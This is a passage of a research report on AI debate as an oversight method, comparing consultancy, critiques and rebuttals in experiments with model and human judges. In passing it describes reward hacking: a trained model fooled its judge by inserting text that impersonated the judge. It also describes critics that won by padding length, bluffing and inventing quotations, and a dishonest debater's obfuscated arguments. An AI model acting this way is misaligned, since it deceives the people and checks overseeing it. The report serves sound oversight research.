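When a model replies in text, the judge can't see a face or gestures, or hear a voice. This matters little for lie detection, where visible behaviour was a poor guide anyway, but more for the research on brief observation, where most of the information came from those cues. In Ambady and Rosenthal's collection, observers given only a transcript had an average correlation of 0.26, the lowest of any format, although the differences between formats weren't significant. The same collection's finding that thirty seconds is as good as five minutes is therefore weak evidence for keeping dialogues with a chatbot short.

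Unlike a suspect, who remembers the last interview and can prepare for the next one, a model without stored memory can start afresh, as participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found when they reset the conversation between questions. A judge can therefore run a version of the fingerprint experiment that police could not, by showing a piece of evidence to one copy of the model, withholding it from another, and comparing the two accounts. If the account changes to fit what the judge has revealed, the judge has reason to doubt it. Agreement between the copies proves much less, because they share the same training and may make the same mistake, as Sonnet's repeated answers sometimes did in the experiments by Sedoc and colleagues.

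The difference in knowledge puts the judge at a disadvantage. A mock suspect knows more than the interviewer only about one afternoon in one shop, and both know how shops and briefcases work. A strong model may know more than the judge about the whole subject, so it can explain an awkward fact in a way the judge can't assess. It has probably also read about withholding evidence and could answer every question as if the judge already had the relevant passage. A consultant doing this while defending a wrong answer would admit more of the truth, which would help the judge, but it could also keep its claims so vague that no single fact contradicts them.

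Finally, suspects know whether they committed the crime, but a model can give a wrong answer without any intent to deceive. An interviewer looking for signs of deceit would then find none, however many questions they asked. Comparing the model's answers with the evidence still works, because a false statement conflicts with the facts whether or not the speaker believes it.

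## Whether an opposing model does more than extra turns

The police trainees could plan their questions around the fingerprints because they knew about them. A judge who hasn't read the story can't ask for a sentence they don't know exists. The third view is that such a judge gains little from more questions and a lot from an opposing model that has the same information as the consultant and argues for the other answer. That opponent can quote the missing sentence in one reply, even if the judge's questions are poor.

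### What an opponent can add in one reply

In the human debate about Pashkov, the honest side quoted the decisive line immediately, while the judge in the "Muck Man" consultancy needed eight replies to get one clause.

An opponent doesn't always settle the question so quickly. In the earlier example, with fourteen equally strong passages for the right answer and six for the wrong one, a lone consultant could make a naive judge 92% confident in the wrong answer after six turns. If an opponent also quotes one passage per turn, the quotations cancel out and the judge stays at 50% for those six turns. The dishonest side then runs out of passages, and after fourteen turns the judge is 96% confident in the right answer. The opponent protects the judge from the first turn on, but the judge still needs the later turns to find the right answer. If one of the fourteen passages were strong enough to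 multiply the odds by 20, and the honest side quoted it first, the judge would be 93% confident in the right answer after a single turn.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition protects a decision-maker who depends on biased sources. Like Milgrom's salesman, these sources can withhold facts but can't misreport them. A sophisticated decision-maker may therefore not need competition, because they draw conclusions from silence. A naive one, who takes every report at face value, can still reach the decision they would make with all the facts if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a debate, if the judge is about to choose the wrong answer, the debater defending the right one will, to avoid losing, reveal whatever would change the judge's mind.

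Competition isn't enough unless the two sides have opposing interests. Two car dealers whose cars have the same faulty brakes will both avoid the subject, so a buyer learns nothing about the brakes by talking to the second. Debate creates opposing interests by rewarding the two sides for opposite verdicts. The opponent must also have the evidence, and the judge must be able to verify it and see what it means. These conditions usually hold when the evidence is a line from a story, but they may not when it is a subtle objection to a proof.

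### The first experiments found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write convincing arguments for both the right answer to a question and a wrong one. These arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the full text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

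Michael and colleagues later got better results from human debates and credited this partly to the debates being longer and more interactive, which would favour extra turns. But Elasky and colleagues cite the two null results as evidence for another explanation, that debate helps less when judges can see the passage. An opponent who mainly supplies missing text is less useful to a judge who already has some of it.

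### Hearing both sides without a rebuttal

An opponent does at least two things for the judge. It argues for the other answer, and it responds to what the first side has said. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories hidden from the judge. The judge, which asked no questions, was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts because the ordinary version sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

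| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other's opening | 77% |

Combining separate scores helps because a judge who is too trusting will overrate both consultants, and the two errors partly cancel. Reading the cases together lets the judge compare them directly. These two steps account for seven of the nine points between one consultant and a debate, and neither involves the two sides replying to each other. In another test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which had no rebuttals, as after two-turn ones.

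The remaining two points may not come from rebuttals either. The consultants had trained alone, while the debaters had trained against an opponent, and this changed how they argued. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first, so a second turn gave the judge almost no new evidence. Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points, while training the consultants brought no clear change.

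Rebuttal might matter more with better debaters. Arnesen and colleagues can't tell whether their models failed to rebut each other properly or the judge ignored good rebuttals. But the result suggests a low-effort option when there are only two candidate answers, which is to have a separate copy of a model defend each one and read the two cases side by side.

### One critique of code and logic

The debates run by Elasky and colleagues need only one proposed answer, so they can be used for the many questions that don't come with a second answer to defend. A model proposes a solution, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic, deciding whether it agrees and explaining why. The critic has no hidden text to reveal, so it has to find an error, such as an input that makes a program fail.

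Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the original paper, they scored judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this measure could favour debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. They replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?* with the change in balanced accuracy, which this report calls judge accuracy. The table combines those figures with the paper's estimate of how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

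| Task | Debaters and judge | Gain in accuracy over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.3 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 13.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.1 points | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.7 points | 67% | 53% |

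In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. This is what we would expect if they had got better at telling the two apart. The size of the gain is less certain, because the first judge's improvement in macro-F1 fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when it was given simpler instructions.

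Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%. If a critic approves 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, its accuracy is 85%. The judge could match that by copying the critic's verdicts, but copying would gain nothing if the critic were no better than the judge. If the judge could also recognise half of the critic's mistaken objections, it would accept 95% of right solutions.

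A critic that is stronger overall doesn't always help the judge. In every pairing, the critic was the larger model, solved more problems than the judge, and was better at assessing solutions than at producing them. But in the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge did when it saw only the answer. Those judges also checked less once a critic was present and tended to summarise what the critic had said. There were only five pairings, and these two problems always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

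### People who read a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested debate, using the same model, number of turns and set of scientific claims as its consultancies. One claim was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. No text was hidden from the judges, and each reply could have at most 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

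In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultancy. The consultancy participants apparently questioned the consultant themselves. The paper doesn't state this outright, but in its description of the method the judge asks the questions, and the researchers ran the consultancies on a chat platform. People in the debate group only read a finished transcript, and they still improved more.

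The two groups started at different accuracies. The debate group began well below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if people had changed their answers at random. Final accuracy differed by about 9 points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size. The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges.

Two other groups in the same project strengthen the case for debate. They read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 away from it. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 away from it. The gain from debate is therefore probably real, but closer to 10 points than to 16.

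Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%.

Debate readers saw six replies and consultancy participants saw only three, so the extra text could explain some of the difference. But in the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw more of the story in consultancy than in debate and still did worse.

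### More turns once an opponent is present

In their 2024 experiments, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. found no improvement from extra turns of debate. Elasky et al. tested this again with newer models and added mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for four versions of each task.

| Task and judge | Answer only | Answer and consultant's defence | Answer and one critique | Critique and rebuttals |
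|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
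| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in four. The largest change was a 0.05 drop for the weakest judge. Where debate helped most, nearly all the benefit came from the first critique.

Extra argument from a consultant did more damage. In all three maths pairings, judges scored 0.07 to 0.11 lower after reading the consultant's defence than after reading the answer alone. On maths, gpt-oss-20B did better after a debate than after a consultancy, but no better than when it saw only the answer, so the opponent had mostly undone the harm of one-sided argument.

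Rebuttals may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics using only the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, often by inserting text that impersonated the judge, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against every solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

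Kenton and colleagues then let the solver reply to the critic. Early tests with the standard judge showed no benefit. The rebuttal did help a weakened judge that couldn't reason privately and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. Training with a critique and a rebuttal worked better than training with a critique alone, which worked better than training with neither. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge without one.

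This is the best evidence here for an extra turn, but the rebuttals weren't careful corrections. The critic often bluffed and invented quotations, and the solver replied in bold and capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, possibly because a judge who can't solve the problem can't recognise a false objection until someone answers it.

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from a few rounds of debate on a different task, in which small models decided whether another model's response was unsafe. A critic looked for violations, a defender answered, and a judge gave the verdict. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

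| Rounds of debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round provided about three-quarters of the total improvement. Agreement peaked at three rounds, and Lin and colleagues attribute the later decline to noise and accumulated errors. But the decline is small and comes from tests with one model, Qwen3-14B, playing all three roles. Debates could also end early if the two sides agreed, so a five-round limit didn't always produce five rounds. The result is stronger evidence for a large early benefit than for three being the best number of rounds.

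More discussion among the judges didn't help either. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, small groups of people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### When the opponent misleads the judge

An opponent trained to win has an incentive to attack right answers as well as wrong ones. In early runs without a word limit, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, since its reward still depended on the judge rejecting them. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably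 exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

They also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can classify solutions correctly may therefore still fail to convince the judge.

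Critics can also mislead judges by making honest mistakes. On the code and maths pairings that Elasky and colleagues examined, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 78–90% when the critic was right and 47–56% when it was wrong. Some of this gap must come from harder problems, on which both critic and judge make more mistakes. But the researchers suspect that judges largely accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, which is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in their paper. Their critics and judges also came from the same model families and may share blind spots, so a critic from another family might be a better safeguard. The critics could also agree with the solver, so these debates lack the guaranteed opposition in Milgrom and Roberts's argument.

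Some weak model judges did worse after a debate than before it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the problem was the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap, with 83.3% against 42.4%. For judges like these, correcting the order bias should come before improving the opponent or adding turns. Stronger judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

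### Flaws that neither side can find

The hardest objection is that some arguments have flaws that even an honest, capable opponent can't find. Beth Barnes, who had been testing debate with Paul Christiano, described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains it using prime numbers.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the numbers that could be its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so the honest opponent knows that something is wrong, but finding the factor could take longer than anyone can wait. If the rules require the opponent to challenge one range, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of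 picking the one that contains the factor. Extra turns barely help, because if the opponent picks the wrong range, the dishonest debater can split it into a thousand smaller ones and truthfully say that none contains a factor.

In this example the judge could run the computer test instead of judging the argument, but there may be no such test for a long argument about whether a research plan is safe.

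In the proposed reply, prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each step a probability of being correct and doesn't have to find the faulty one. In this example, it could say that each range is 99.9% likely to contain no factor, which is consistent with one factor hidden among the thousand ranges. To attack these estimates, the dishonest debater has to show where they are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the factor is either. The opponent can then defend its position with about as much compute as the dishonest debater uses.

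The guarantee depends on honest arguments being stable, which means that small errors in the probabilities of individual steps don't change the conclusion. An honest argument that a number is prime would fail this condition if it relied on the same thousand ranges. An estimate of 99.9% that a range contains no factor would be almost right for every range, but a judge who treated the ranges as independent would find only a 37% chance that all thousand contain none. The honest debater would need an argument that still holds with a little doubt about each step, and for some true claims nobody may know of one.
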